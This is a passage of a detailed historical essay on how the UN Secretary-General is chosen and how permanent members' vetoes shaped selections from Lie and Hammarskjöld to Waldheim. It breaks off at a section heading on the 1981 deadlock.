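# Great-power vetoes over choosing the UN Secretary-General

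## How the UN Secretary-General is chosen and where the veto applies

The UN Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the organisation's staff. The General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council. The Council has fifteen members. Five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) sit permanently, and any one can veto a recommendation by voting against it. The Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they have no veto. Nine people have held the post since 1946. The term of the ninth, António Guterres of Portugal, ends on 31 December 2026, and by 4 December the Council had held ten informal ballots without agreeing on a successor.

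The Preparatory Commission of the United Nations (1945), which planned the new organisation in London, divided the job into six functions: administrative and executive, technical, financial, political, representational, and running the Secretariat. Much of this is large-scale administration, but governments care who holds the post because of its other powers. The Secretary-General appoints the staff, may mediate in disputes, and under Article 99 of the UN Charter can bring before the Security Council any matter that he or she thinks may threaten international peace. The Commission noted that no head of an international organisation had held such a right before. Even a government that is pulling back from the UN wants a say in the choice. In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from 31 UN entities, yet according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*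 (2026), a US official looked forward to a Secretary-General who would share Washington's vision of returning the UN to its founding purpose of keeping the peace.

### The Charter and resolution 11(I)

Under Article 97 of the Charter, the Secretary-General is "appointed by the General Assembly upon the recommendation of the Security Council". Article 27(3) requires nine votes in favour, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, for this and every other Council decision that is not procedural. In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision. Sievers and Daws, in *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, give the example of 1953, when the Council recommended Dag Hammarskjöld of Sweden although the Republic of China, which then held the Chinese seat, abstained. A candidate therefore needs at least nine of the fifteen votes and no negative vote from a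 permanent member. Before 1966, the Council had eleven members and the threshold was seven.

The Charter does not specify the length of the term, the number of names the Council may put forward or the majority needed in the General Assembly. The Assembly filled these gaps on 24 January 1946 in resolution 11(I), *Terms of Appointment of the Secretary-General*. It set a five-year term for the first Secretary-General, renewable for another five, and left the Assembly and the Council free to change the term for later ones. It required a simple majority in the Assembly, unless the Assembly decides to require two thirds. The same rules apply to renewals and first appointments. Discussion was to be private and any vote secret.

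The Assembly also thought it "desirable" for the Council to put forward only one candidate. This was a request, but the Council has never sent more than one name, according to Security Council Report's *Power, Process and Participation* (2026). The practice greatly strengthens the Council's position, because the Assembly can only accept or refuse the candidate, and it has never refused. It is doubtful that the drafters of the Charter intended this. According to the United Nations' *Article 97*, an official digest of practice under the Charter, one delegate told the Assembly in 1950 that participants at the San Francisco conference of 1945 had generally believed the Council could nominate two, three or more people. Some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, took up the idea of several names in 2015 but could not agree on how to pursue it. A longer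 list would leave the veto in place, since each name would have to be acceptable to all five permanent members, but those members would no longer control which of the listed candidates got the job.

### Why the recommendation is open to veto

Article 97 does not mention a veto. The Preparatory Commission inferred one by reading the article together with Article 27. The Commission considered it "clear" that a nomination required the concurring votes of the permanent members, and it offered no further argument. The General Assembly copied the Commission's paragraph almost word for word into resolution 11(I).

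On 3 May 1945, the American, British, Soviet and Chinese delegations met in San Francisco to agree on amendments to the draft Charter. The Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a two-year term, with the Secretary-General and four deputies all drawn from the permanent members, so that each of the five would hold the top post once in ten years. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, objected. According to the US State Department's *Minutes of the Second Four-Power Consultative Meeting on Charter Proposals* (1945), he insisted that these officials would be international civil servants, not representatives of their countries, and that those who did good work should stay on. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then gave way on the deputies' nationality and accepted a three-year term. By June the four governments had jointly proposed that the Assembly elect the Secretary-General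 for a three-year term on the Council's recommendation, with re-election allowed, as a British minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1945).

The final Charter sets no term of office for the Secretary-General. In 1950, when the Assembly was debating whether to keep the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie of Norway, in office against Soviet opposition, some delegates said the drafters had dropped the term so that a veto could not prevent re-election. These delegates had an interest in the answer, and their opponents could cite resolution 11(I), which applies the same rules to reappointment as to a first appointment. But if the delegates were right, the drafters saw from the start that a veto over a sitting Secretary-General differed from a veto over a newcomer.

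The Soviet side defended the veto in the same debate, arguing that unanimity among the permanent members ensured that the Secretary-General would be acceptable to all the member states and not just to a majority of them. This argument has some merit, since a mediator whom one great power will not receive is of limited use. The veto also means that the five permanent members settle the matter largely among themselves. The US State Department's *Minutes by the United States Delegation of the Five-Power Informal Meeting* (1946) show that their representatives met at Claridge's Hotel in London on 23 January 1946 to discuss six names for the first Secretary-General, the day before the Assembly adopted resolution 11(I).

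### From nomination to appointment

A selection now opens with a joint letter from the presidents of the Assembly and the Council, inviting member states to nominate candidates. They signed the letter for the 2026 selection on 25 November 2025. At least one state must nominate each candidate, and a state may have only one candidate at a time. Candidates publish a statement of their plans and disclose who is funding their campaign. Since the 2016 selection, they have also answered questions at public hearings in the Assembly. Nominations have no closing date. Some governments wanted one, but others preferred to allow late nominations in case the Council deadlocked over the front-runners and needed another candidate.

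The Council then holds straw polls, informal secret ballots that it adopted in 1981 to break a deadlock. No formal Council document governs them. Individual ambassadors who had presided over the Council wrote the only guidelines, including the Indonesian ambassador's Wisnumurti Guidelines of 1996. Each member receives a separate sheet for each candidate and marks it "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". Members may encourage as many candidates as they like.

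Council members take care to hide how they vote. In the 2016 polls, they had ten minutes to fill in the sheets, used identical pens and folded each sheet three times. The Council president read out every vote and held up the paper while two tellers watched, then shredded the ballots. Each candidate had a separate sheet because in earlier selections all the names had been on one ballot, and members could guess whose it was from the pattern of marks. One member blocked any official announcement of the results, but the totals leaked after every round.

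In the early rounds, all fifteen Council members vote on white paper. The Council may later switch to a colour-coded ballot, in which the permanent members vote on red paper and the elected members on white. Suppose a candidate has twelve encouragements, two discouragements and one "no opinion". On all-white ballots, the candidate looks strong, but members can't tell whether a permanent member objects. If the colour-coded ballot shows both discouragements on white paper, the candidate has the votes to win. If one is on red, a permanent member is probably ready to use its veto. The other members learn how many of the five permanent members object, but not which ones, unless a government discloses its vote or colleagues work it out.

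A discouragement on red paper is still only a signal, and it does not always end a candidacy. *The Votes That Make a Secretary-General* (Global Observatory, 2026) claims that a single one would, but also reports that in 1996 France discouraged Kofi Annan of Ghana from the start, then relented, and Annan got the post. The Council decides when to switch to coloured paper. It did so at the fourth poll in 2006 and the sixth in 2016, and both times that poll was the last.

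The veto itself applies at the next stage. Under Rule 48 of its rules of procedure, the Council must discuss and decide its recommendation at a private meeting. It considers a draft resolution that names the candidate and, since 1976, gives the dates of the term. If the straw polls have produced a single candidate with no red "discourage" votes, the members can adopt the resolution by acclamation, without a count, as they did for Annan, Ban Ki-moon of South Korea and Guterres. Otherwise they vote by secret ballot, and if the candidate fails, they suspend the meeting and consult.

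Until 1981 the Council screened candidates in formal ballots, and vetoes were routine. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The Process for Selecting the Secretary General of the United Nations* (2025) lists a Soviet veto against Max Jakobson of Finland in 1971, and Chinese vetoes in 1971 and 1976 against Kurt Waldheim of Austria, who took office once China stopped opposing him. The full number of vetoes is hard to establish. The Global Observatory's *Vetoes, Zombie Candidates, and the Lowest Common Denominator* (2016) attributes this to the secrecy of the process and, since 1981, to the straw polls, which make the record even less clear. If a candidate withdraws after a red "discourage" vote, the prospect of a veto has blocked them, but no veto is cast.

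In the last step, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General. Its rules call for a secret ballot in a private meeting, but it has always met in public for this purpose and last used a secret ballot in 1966. Since then it has usually made the appointment by acclamation, within days of receiving the candidate's name.

### How the votes add up

Under the rule, a "no" from a permanent member has quite a different effect from any other missing "yes" vote, as three hypothetical results of a formal vote show.

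| Candidate | Yes | No (permanent) | No (elected) | Abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Fails: one veto |
| B | 9 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Wins the recommendation |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7 | Fails: one vote short |

To be recommended by the Security Council, a candidate needs at least nine of its fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. A candidate with fourteen votes therefore fails if the one opponent is a permanent member. A candidate with nine votes in favour, four against and two abstentions succeeds if all four opponents are elected members. Even if all five permanent members abstained, a candidate backed by nine of the ten elected members would be recommended.

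Nobody votes against candidate C, but the candidate fails because seven members withhold their support, leaving only eight votes. Any seven members can do this, so the elected members can block a candidate if seven of them act together. Guterres has called this a "sixth veto power". Using it takes a good deal of organising, whereas a permanent member can block a candidate alone.

The Global Observatory also argues that the elected members have influence because they cast two thirds of the votes in every straw poll. This lets them decide who looks like a front-runner, and vetoing a clear front-runner does some damage to a permanent member's reputation. The argument is plausible, and France's change of mind over Annan fits it, although France reportedly also got an understanding about a senior UN post. But the damage is only political, and secret ballots limit it.

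### Regional rotation

The UN sorts its members into five regional groups, and since the 1980s many governments have held that the post should rotate among them, though the Charter does not require this. According to Security Council Report, some Council members regard rotation as a principle the Council should follow. Others do not consider it binding but are willing to vote for wider diversity case by case. The rest want the best candidate regardless of region.

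Through Guterres, Western Europeans have held eight terms, Asians four, Africans three, Latin Americans two and Eastern Europeans none. Most of the Western European terms date from before 1981, when nobody formally invoked rotation. From then until 2016 the post went to Latin America, then Africa, then Asia. Some of this was the result of bargaining. John Bolton, the US ambassador to the UN in 2006, traced Asia's turn that year to a 2001 deal in which Asian states supported a second term for Annan and African states promised to vote for an Asian next. The General Assembly had endorsed "due regard" for regional rotation in 1997. In 2016 Eastern European states claimed their turn, but the Security Council recommended Guterres, who is Portuguese.

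The joint letter for 2026 refers only to "the importance of regional diversity", and in October 2025 the United States called for a choice based purely on merit and invited candidates from every region. Regional rotation therefore matters only as much as the permanent members want it to. Any of them can enforce it by discouraging every candidate from outside the region whose turn it is, or undermine it by discouraging that region's favourites.

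### First appointment, reappointment and removal

When a permanent member blocks a first appointment, it rejects a candidate who has no record as Secretary-General, and the Council looks for someone else.

Resolution 11(I) applies the same rules to reappointment, so a Secretary-General who wants a second term needs a new recommendation. Any one permanent member can block it, after five years of seeing how the Secretary-General has acted in office. Ban, who served two terms, told the Council in December 2025 that this arrangement leaves Secretaries-General "overly dependent" on the permanent members, and argued for a single, non-renewable seven-year term. Proposals on the length of the term had come up in the Assembly's negotiations earlier that year, but apparently none was acceptable to the permanent members.

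The Assembly went around a veto once, in 1950, when it extended Lie's term by three years without a new recommendation from the Council. Sievers and Daws doubt that this could happen again. The Council's original recommendation of Lie had set no end date, so the Assembly could claim to be still acting on it. Every recommendation since 1976 has specified the dates of the term. They also cite the International Court of Justice, which advised in 1950 that the Assembly cannot admit a new member state without a Council recommendation. The Charter uses the same words for admitting members, "upon the recommendation of the Security Council", as it does in Article 97. They describe the result as a "dual key", meaning that the Council and the Assembly must both agree.

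The Charter has no procedure for removing a Secretary-General in mid-term. A permanent member that turns against a serving Secretary-General can refuse to deal with him, press him to resign or wait for his term to end, but it cannot use its veto to remove him. In 2025 the General Assembly provided for an "unforeseen interruption" of a term, after which the Assembly and the Security Council must start an expedited selection. This provision covers filling a vacancy and does not give anyone the power to remove a Secretary-General. The replacement would again need the assent of all five permanent members.

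### Independence

Article 100 of the Charter forbids the Secretary-General to seek or receive instructions from any government, and obliges member states not to try to influence him or her. Every Secretary-General swears an oath to the same effect. A cautious Secretary-General could fulfil these legal duties and still avoid every decision that might annoy Washington, Moscow or Beijing. Independence in the sense that matters for the veto also requires the ability and willingness to act against a powerful state's wishes when the job calls for it.

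The Preparatory Commission understood that career prospects could compromise an official's independence as easily as orders could. It asked governments not to offer a departing Secretary-General, at least immediately, a post in which his confidential knowledge might embarrass other members. It also warned that officials on loan from national administrations could not be expected to put the international interest first if they "remain dependant upon them for their future", so it wanted most of the Secretariat on career contracts. By contrast, it recommended a five-year term for the Secretary-General, renewable only if no permanent member objected.

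## The Soviet Union against Trygve Lie and Dag Hammarskjöld, 1950–1961

Trygve Lie was the first Secretary-General to need a renewal, because his five-year term ended in February 1951. By then he had given the Soviet Union a strong reason to refuse, although it had originally favoured him. In 1946 he was its candidate for president of the General Assembly, a vote he lost by 28 to 23, and according to TIME's *End of a Friendship* Moscow then warmly approved his election as Secretary-General. Brian Urquhart, who worked in the Secretariat for both Lie and his successor, recalls in *Character Sketches* that the press had mentioned more glamorous names. The Soviets would have accepted none of them, but Lie had been foreign minister of Norway, a wartime ally that Moscow regarded well.

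In early 1950 Lie was on worse terms with the Republic of China than with the Soviet Union. The Nationalist government had lost the civil war and fled to Taiwan but still held China's seat, which Lie wanted to give to the Communists. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council over the same question when North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. With no Soviet delegate present to veto it, the Council asked member states to send military help to the South. Lie strongly supported the decision. He had been testing the political powers of his office since 1946. Barnes, in *Dumbarton Oaks, the Secretary General and the Korean War*, judges his support for the decision his most controversial intervention.

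### The veto of October 1950

The Security Council considered Trygve Lie's reappointment on 12 October 1950, in a private meeting recorded in the US State Department's *Extract From Daily Secret Summary No. 75* (1950). The Soviet ambassador, Yakov Malik, nominated Poland's foreign minister, Zygmunt Modzelewski, who received only the Soviet vote. Lie received nine of the eleven votes, with the Republic of China abstaining, but the Soviet Union vetoed his reappointment.

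Malik complained that Lie had tried to turn an impartial organisation into an instrument of American policy. He repeated another delegate's joke that Lie was Secretary-General when in Europe and a US assistant secretary of state when in America. Yugoslavia's delegate, Aleš Bebler, replied that Lie had gone to Moscow to seek agreement among the great powers and favoured admitting the new Chinese government, which Washington opposed. So Malik was exaggerating, but Lie had taken a side in a war, and the veto let a permanent member that backed the other side punish him.

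The US ambassador, Warren Austin, assured the Council that he would abstain on Modzelewski rather than veto him. Malik retorted that he would be just as magnanimous if he were sure the other side's candidate would fail without a veto. He had a point, since the United States had enough friends on the Council to defeat most proposals by withholding votes. The Soviet Union lacked such support, and by TIME's count its vote against Lie was its 46th veto.

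### How Washington held off other candidates

The Soviet Union was ready to vote for almost anyone but Lie, and its diplomats offered to support Latin American, Indian and Filipino candidates. On 18 October, India proposed that each Council member secretly name two people, that the permanent members strike out anyone they could not accept, and that the Council choose from whoever remained.

Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, immediately asked the British and French foreign ministers to oppose the plan. In his message, printed as the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1950), he warned that the Soviet Union would begin by deleting Lie's name, cancelling a choice that nine members had made. He expected the procedure to leave no names at all. He also predicted that people would see any substitute as the product of coercion, and that those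 who had forced the choice would keep pressuring the person chosen. His concern about independence was serious, but it applies to every candidate who gets the job after a veto, and the next Secretary-General's record did not support it.

The Indian plan fell one vote short. The Soviet Union then nominated three people, including Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico, who looked able to win because he could expect six votes and France was willing to give the seventh to any candidate who needed it. Acheson decided that the United States would veto any Latin American, and President Truman authorised this. The United States had never cast a veto and had promised to reserve it for matters affecting its own security. It did not have to cast one this time, because France agreed under American pressure to abstain on everyone but Lie, and Padilla Nervo withdrew.

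Charles Malik, a Lebanese diplomat and another candidate, remarked that Moscow was now offering to vote even for anti-communists, a chance he thought too rare to waste. On 25 October he and Carlos Romulo of the Philippines each received four votes in favour, none against and seven abstentions. The Council then told the Assembly in a letter that it could not agree on a candidate. The Soviet Union voted against sending the letter, but the question was procedural, so its vote was not a veto.

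### The Assembly extends Lie's term

US officials had prepared for this outcome before the Council voted. *Appointment of the Secretary-General*, a State Department position paper for the American delegation, accepted that a Council recommendation was subject to the veto and that the Assembly had meant reappointment to require such a recommendation. But it argued that nobody in 1946 had considered what should happen if the Council could not agree on a candidate.

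The paper offered two solutions. The Assembly could amend its 1946 resolution to give Lie a longer term, or it could declare that he would stay until the Council and the Assembly agreed on a successor. The officials thought the declaration easier to defend legally because it left the 1946 resolution unchanged. But Lie would not know how much longer he had the job, and they doubted that anyone in that position would act boldly or speak frankly.

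The Assembly chose a fixed term of three years, a compromise after the United States had preferred five, Britain no more than two, and France one. On 1 November 1950 it adopted resolution 492(V), continuing Lie in office. The UN General Assembly's *Continuation in office of the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (1950) records 46 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions, with one member not voting. The Assembly's president had suggested a secret ballot, but after an objection the delegates voted by show of hands. The five members of the Soviet bloc voted against, and six Arab states, Australia and the Republic of China abstained.

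The United Nations digest of Charter practice records the legal arguments. The Soviet bloc said that Article 97 makes the Council's recommendation a condition of any appointment, so without one the Assembly had nothing to discuss and should not have put the item on its agenda. It also argued that calling the measure an "extension" made no difference, because the Charter does not mention extensions and the rule on renewals in resolution 11(I) was still in force. Some abstaining countries also had legal doubts. One delegate thought that the Assembly could change the length of the term, but not retroactively for a Secretary-General already in office.

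The resolution's supporters answered that the Council's open-ended recommendation of 1946 still stood. Only the Assembly had set the five-year term, they said, so only it could change the term, and doing so was not a reappointment. They also argued that the step was necessary because the Council had reported that it was deadlocked and the UN could not do without its chief administrative officer. In their view, the Charter had to be read in a way that kept the organisation working.

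The supporters had a reasonable case on the length of the term, because the Council had left that to the Assembly. But if the Assembly can extend a term once without the Council, it can do so repeatedly, and the veto then covers only the first appointment. The American position paper had acknowledged that amending the 1946 resolution would leave the Council with no function except to recommend a candidate. The appeal to necessity was even weaker, since the Council was deadlocked partly because Washington would consider nobody but Lie. Francis Plimpton, a former US deputy representative at the UN, conceded in 1966 that the vote had hardly any legality. Supporters of Boutros Boutros-Ghali hoped to use the precedent against an American veto in 1996, but the Council did not agree.

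### Lie's last two years

The Assembly extended Lie's term but could not make the Soviet Union deal with him. Before the vote, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vishinsky, had warned that his government would never recognise the extension, according to TIME's *Three Years More*. Once the original term ran out, the Soviet Union treated the office as vacant and addressed its letters to "The Secretariat". According to *Trygve Lie Resigns*, a November 1952 newspaper report in Papers Past, Soviet diplomats behaved as if Lie did not exist, which distressed him.

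Lie was also under attack in the United States, where politicians were hunting for communists among the UN's American staff. He blamed the combination of Soviet and American pressure for making his position untenable, according to the Norwegian Foreign Ministry's *Trygve Lie’s seven years for peace*. Urquhart adds that many of Lie's own staff scorned him for how he handled the American campaign. The break with Moscow may have made Washington harder to resist, because a Secretary-General whom one superpower ignores has more reason to avoid a quarrel with the other.

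Lie announced his resignation on 10 November 1952. Armistice talks had begun in Korea, and he thought a successor whom every member state supported could do more to conclude them. *Resignation of Mr Lie* (The Press, 1952) reported that Tass, the Soviet news agency, called him an agent of American "aggressive circles". The Assembly never voted on the resignation. In April 1953 its president announced that the Assembly was accepting it by taking up the appointment of a successor.

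### The compromise of 1953

This time the permanent members blocked one another's candidates in several directions. A candidate still needed only seven votes.

| Date (1953) | Candidate | For | Against | Abstaining | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Carlos Romulo, Philippines | 5 | 2 | 4 | France, Soviet Union |
| 13 March | Stanisław Skrzeszewski, Poland | 1 | 3 | 7 | France, United Kingdom, United States |
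| 13 March | Lester Pearson, Canada | 9 | 1 | 1 | Soviet Union |
| 19 March | Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, India | 2 | 1 | 8 | Republic of China |
| 31 March | Dag Hammarskjöld, Sweden | 10 | 0 | 1 | None |

Pearson was the only candidate who lost solely because of a veto; the others who failed also lacked the votes. The objections were mainly political rather than about ability. France disliked Romulo's views on its colonies. The Republic of China opposed Pandit because India had recognised the Communist government in Beijing. Britain's own ambassador considered Nasrollah Entezam of Iran capable, but Britain said it would veto him because Iran had nationalised a British oil company.

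At the end of March the French ambassador, Henri Hoppenot, suggested Hammarskjöld, a Swedish minister and former finance official. The Soviet Union agreed, which surprised the Western delegations, and Vishinsky seconded the proposal, according to the United Nations' *Events of 1953*. Officials in Washington had to find out quickly who Hammarskjöld was. He had not known that he was under consideration and at first took the news for an April Fool's joke.

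British officials, however, knew Hammarskjöld well and thought highly of his ability and integrity, according to Frederick Boland (1953) in *Letter from Frederick H. Boland to Seán Nunan*, a confidential report sent from London to Dublin two days later. The British government would have preferred Pearson but was well satisfied with Hammarskjöld.

The permanent members did not foresee how Hammarskjöld would use the office. According to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *UN Secretary-General*, the Council thought it had found a competent administrator who would not challenge the existing order. Melber writes in *Dag Hammarskjöld, the United Nations and Africa* (2012) that the big powers took him for a humble servant of their interests. Both accounts come from admirers writing long afterwards, but the events of the next eight years support them.

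### Hammarskjöld and the great powers

The United States was the first to object. In June 1954, Guatemala asked the Security Council for help against an invasion that Washington was secretly backing, and the United States wanted the Organization of American States to handle the matter instead. Hammarskjöld wrote a memorandum on the case. A reply dated 8 July 1954, in his papers at the National Library of Sweden (1954), conveys Washington's "strong objection" to his circulating or disclosing it. The Americans did not dispute his legal right to do so, but said that what he presented as a dry factual review was a tendentious attack on their position.

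A few months later, at the Assembly's request, Hammarskjöld flew to Beijing to seek the release of captured American airmen, which mattered a great deal to Washington. In 1956, after Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, he organised the UN force that supervised their withdrawal. He had now worked against the policies of three permanent members. Any of them could have vetoed his second term, yet in September 1957 the Council recommended him unanimously, with no other candidate.

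The 1957 vote shows that a permanent member with a grievance does not always use its veto. Britain and France had lost at Suez, where both superpowers opposed them, and vetoing Hammarskjöld would have isolated them further. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was already isolated when it vetoed Lie's reappointment in 1950, and it regarded Korea as a continuing fight.

The permanent members were poor judges of what a candidate would do. The Soviet Union supported both Lie and Hammarskjöld when they were first appointed and later tried to remove each of them. A government decides whether to veto a candidate based on what it knows at the time, and it can't know how that person will respond to a war that has not begun. These are only two cases, from the UN's first years, when the powers of the office were unusually unclear. Still, the veto affected who was available. Urquhart asks who with the qualities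 that Lie lacked could have been acceptable to both East and West. Hammarskjöld had those qualities, but the Soviet and American governments had not yet noticed them when he was chosen in 1953.

### The troika proposal

The Congo became independent from Belgium in 1960 and was soon in political chaos, with one province, Katanga, breaking away. The Council authorised a UN force with the Soviet Union's vote. The resolutions gave Hammarskjöld broad instructions, and once the Congolese president and prime minister fell out, the Council could not agree on what those instructions meant. The Soviet Union backed the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, and accused Hammarskjöld of helping Lumumba's enemies.

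Hammarskjöld was halfway through his second term, and the Soviet Union could neither veto nor remove him, so it attacked the office itself. On 23 September 1960, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to the General Assembly that three people replace the Secretary-General, one each from the Western, communist and neutral states. All three would have to agree before the Secretariat could act. The plan became known as the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses.

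The troika would have given each bloc a far stronger veto than the one in Article 97. Under the existing system, the Soviet Union could block a candidate once every five years and could block a Council resolution before it was adopted, but the Secretary-General then carried the resolution out. Under the troika, the communist, Western or neutral member could have stopped the work at any later point, for example by refusing to agree to orders for UN troops. A permanent member could have voted publicly for a peacekeeping force and then had its bloc's official obstruct it.

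Khrushchev's complaint had some substance. Hammarskjöld was taking political decisions that nobody had clearly authorised, and several of his closest advisers on the Congo were Americans. But Hammarskjöld could have appointed different advisers without dividing the office. John F. Kennedy, who became US president in 1961, objected that even a troika has only one driver. The troika would also have required amending the Charter, which refers to a single Secretary-General. All five permanent members must ratify amendments, and the Western powers were certain to refuse.

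### Hammarskjöld's reply

On 3 October 1960, Khrushchev called on Hammarskjöld to resign. Hammarskjöld told the Assembly the same day that resigning would be easy, and that resisting a great power was harder than giving way to it. The Soviet Union had made clear that it would not accept any one person as his successor, so his departure would leave the UN without an effective executive. In his view the smaller states, unlike the great powers, needed the UN for their protection, and he would stay for as long as they wished.

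After Lumumba's murder became known in February 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would no longer recognise Hammarskjöld as Secretary-General. It had done the same to Lie, but Hammarskjöld had been reappointed with the Soviet vote, so no one could question his legal title.

Hammarskjöld gave his fullest answer in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961. Khrushchev had told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. If that were true, no international official could be impartial, and the only fair arrangement would be for each bloc to have its own. In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Hammarskjöld (1961) replied that this confused having opinions with acting on them. An official may have sympathies and dislikes, but he must be aware of them and keep them from influencing his decisions, as judges do.

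He then turned to the harder question of what an official should do when the Council gives him a task and its members disagree about what it means. Refusing to act until they agreed would mean abandoning the task, and it would not be neutral, because it would help one side. Hammarskjöld thought the official should go ahead, guided by the Charter, legal precedent and consultation with member states. Some personal judgment would remain, and there the official had to rely on his integrity. If respect for law and truth then brought him into conflict with a government, Hammarskjöld considered the conflict a sign of the official's neutrality.

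The comparison with judges is helpful but incomplete, because a judge usually has a detailed body of law to apply and a higher court to correct mistakes. Hammarskjöld had only a few vague resolutions, and the body that could have corrected him was deadlocked. His argument shows that impartial conduct is possible, but it could not assure a suspicious government that a particular official was acting impartially, and the Soviet Union had little reason to trust his word. The troika, however, would have left that suspicion in place and added two more officials who could be suspected of partiality. Hammarskjöld warned that giving up an international civil service would mean giving up internationalism, and that peace might be lost as a result.

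### U Thant and his assistants

On 18 September 1961 Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, on his way to negotiate with the leader of Katanga. The Charter did not provide for replacing a Secretary-General mid-term. The United States and Britain argued that the Assembly could fill the post on its own for the rest of the term, which would have avoided a Soviet veto, as in 1950. Washington wanted the Assembly's president, Mongi Slim of Tunisia, to carry out the duties. Slim insisted that the candidates go to the Security Council first, and the Soviet Union, India and several other states also held that the Council had to act.

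The five permanent members could not all meet because the Soviet Union would not sit down with the Republic of China, so the Soviet and American ambassadors, Valerian Zorin and Adlai Stevenson, negotiated between themselves. By early October, Moscow had agreed to a single acting Secretary-General, and both governments had accepted U Thant, a diplomat from Burma (now Myanmar). That year the Soviet Union also opposed the Western choice to head the International Atomic Energy Agency, where it had no veto.

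Zorin and Stevenson then spent four more weeks negotiating over Thant's senior assistants. The Soviet Union asked for three, whom Thant would be obliged to consult, and wanted him to promise in advance to act "in agreement" with them. That would in effect have brought back much of the troika. The United States wanted five, whom Thant could consult if he chose, and insisted on his freedom to act. The Soviet Union moved to four, one each from the United States, the Soviet Union, Africa and Latin America. When the United States held out for a fifth from Western Europe, the Soviet Union proposed six or seven to include Eastern Europe. Britain told its ambassador to accept seven but not four, while the State Department would accept only five.

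The number of assistants mattered less than whether they could stop Thant from acting. On 1 November Stevenson suggested letting Thant decide how many to have, and the Soviet Union agreed. Thant drafted a declaration that did not commit him to a number. On 3 November the Council recommended him unanimously, and that afternoon the Assembly appointed him acting Secretary-General for the rest of Hammarskjöld's term by 103 votes to none.

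## The 1981 deadlock and the first straw polls

U Thant stayed in office until the end of 1971. By then the People's Republic of China had taken over the Chinese seat from the Nationalist government in Taiwan, and with it a veto that neither superpower controlled. China vetoed Kurt Waldheim of Austria in the selections of 1971, 1976 and 1981. It relented in the first two but not in the third, and the Security Council devised the straw poll to break the deadlock.

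### Waldheim's accidental win in 1971

The United States wanted Max Jakobson, Finland's ambassador to the UN. In May 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in the margin of a memorandum that Jakobson looked "alright to me", according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume V, United Nations, 1969–1972*. The Soviet Union and the Arab states opposed Jakobson. Their diplomats said that Jakobson, who had Jewish ancestry, would be open to Zionist pressure, while Western diplomats suspected that Moscow's real objection was to his views on Finland's relations with the Soviet Union. JTA's *Waldheim New UN Secretary General*, a news report from the day after the vote, said that the Soviet government preferred the cautious Waldheim to the activist Jakobson.

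Washington saw Waldheim as a fallback. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* (1971), Secretary of State William Rogers told George H. W. Bush, then ambassador to the UN, that Waldheim had no opponents. Rogers considered this Waldheim's greatest asset as a candidate and his greatest liability as a Secretary-General, since a man with no opponents was unlikely to do anything that would make him enemies. He also told Bush to avoid choosing by elimination, which he feared would knock out most of the strongest candidates early.

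The Council voted on 17, 20 and 21 December. Bush reported the second ballot in the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* (1971). Waldheim had eleven votes, Carlos Ortiz de Rozas of Argentina ten and Jakobson nine, but each had received one veto, which blocked him. Finnish diplomats concluded that China had vetoed Waldheim, that the Soviet Union had vetoed the other two, and that the United States and Britain had both voted for Waldheim.

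Bush now had to guess whether China would veto Waldheim again. The Finns and Norwegians told him they had firm assurances that it would do so "to the bitter end". But Waldheim said Chinese officials had promised to support him on a later ballot if their favourite, Felipe Herrera of Chile, could not win. An Italian diplomat had heard much the same from the Chinese ambassador. Bush noted that the Norwegian ambassador had so far predicted Chinese positions best.

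On 21 December the American and British delegations received instructions to prevent Waldheim's selection. They decided to abstain if they were reasonably certain of a Chinese veto. Bush wanted the British ambassador to ask the Chinese directly, but the ambassador thought this would only arouse suspicion. The two delegations asked the Finns and Norwegians instead and got the same assurance as before. They then abstained, but China also abstained.

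| Candidate, third ballot | For | Against | Abstaining | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Ortiz de Rozas, Argentina | 12 | 3 | 0 | Soviet Union |
| Kurt Waldheim, Austria | 11 | 1 | 3 | None |
| Max Jakobson, Finland | 9 | 5 | 1 | Soviet Union |

Waldheim won with one vote fewer than Ortiz de Rozas. The United States and Britain each had a veto and orders to keep Waldheim out, but neither wanted to use its veto if China would veto him instead. A newspaper report in Papers Past described delegates going into the meeting pessimistic because they also expected a Chinese veto.

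China's abstention was probably not a mistake. In the State Department's *Airgram From the Mission to the United Nations* (1972), American diplomats admitted they did not know the reason. They guessed that China had not wanted to be the only country blocking a choice, or had decided that Waldheim was the best candidate nobody else would veto. If either guess was right, the Austrians' information was accurate and Bush had believed the wrong people.

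### China's symbolic veto in 1976

By 1976 all the permanent members were willing to accept Waldheim, and both superpowers supported his reappointment. One Asian diplomat said the big powers wanted a colourless administrator who did as he was told. China would have preferred someone from the Third World, the developing countries that made up most of the UN's membership. It encouraged several of them to put forward a rival, but its foreign minister also let it be known that China would not block Waldheim's reappointment.

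The only other candidate on the ballot was Luis Echeverría, who had just finished his term as president of Mexico. On 7 December China voted for him and vetoed Waldheim. The Council immediately held a second ballot, in which China dropped its veto and Waldheim won with fourteen votes to Echeverría's three. The veto delayed Waldheim's win by only one ballot, but it put on record that China objected to another European. It also gave him reason to think, five years later, that he could wait out a Chinese veto.

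### Sixteen ballots

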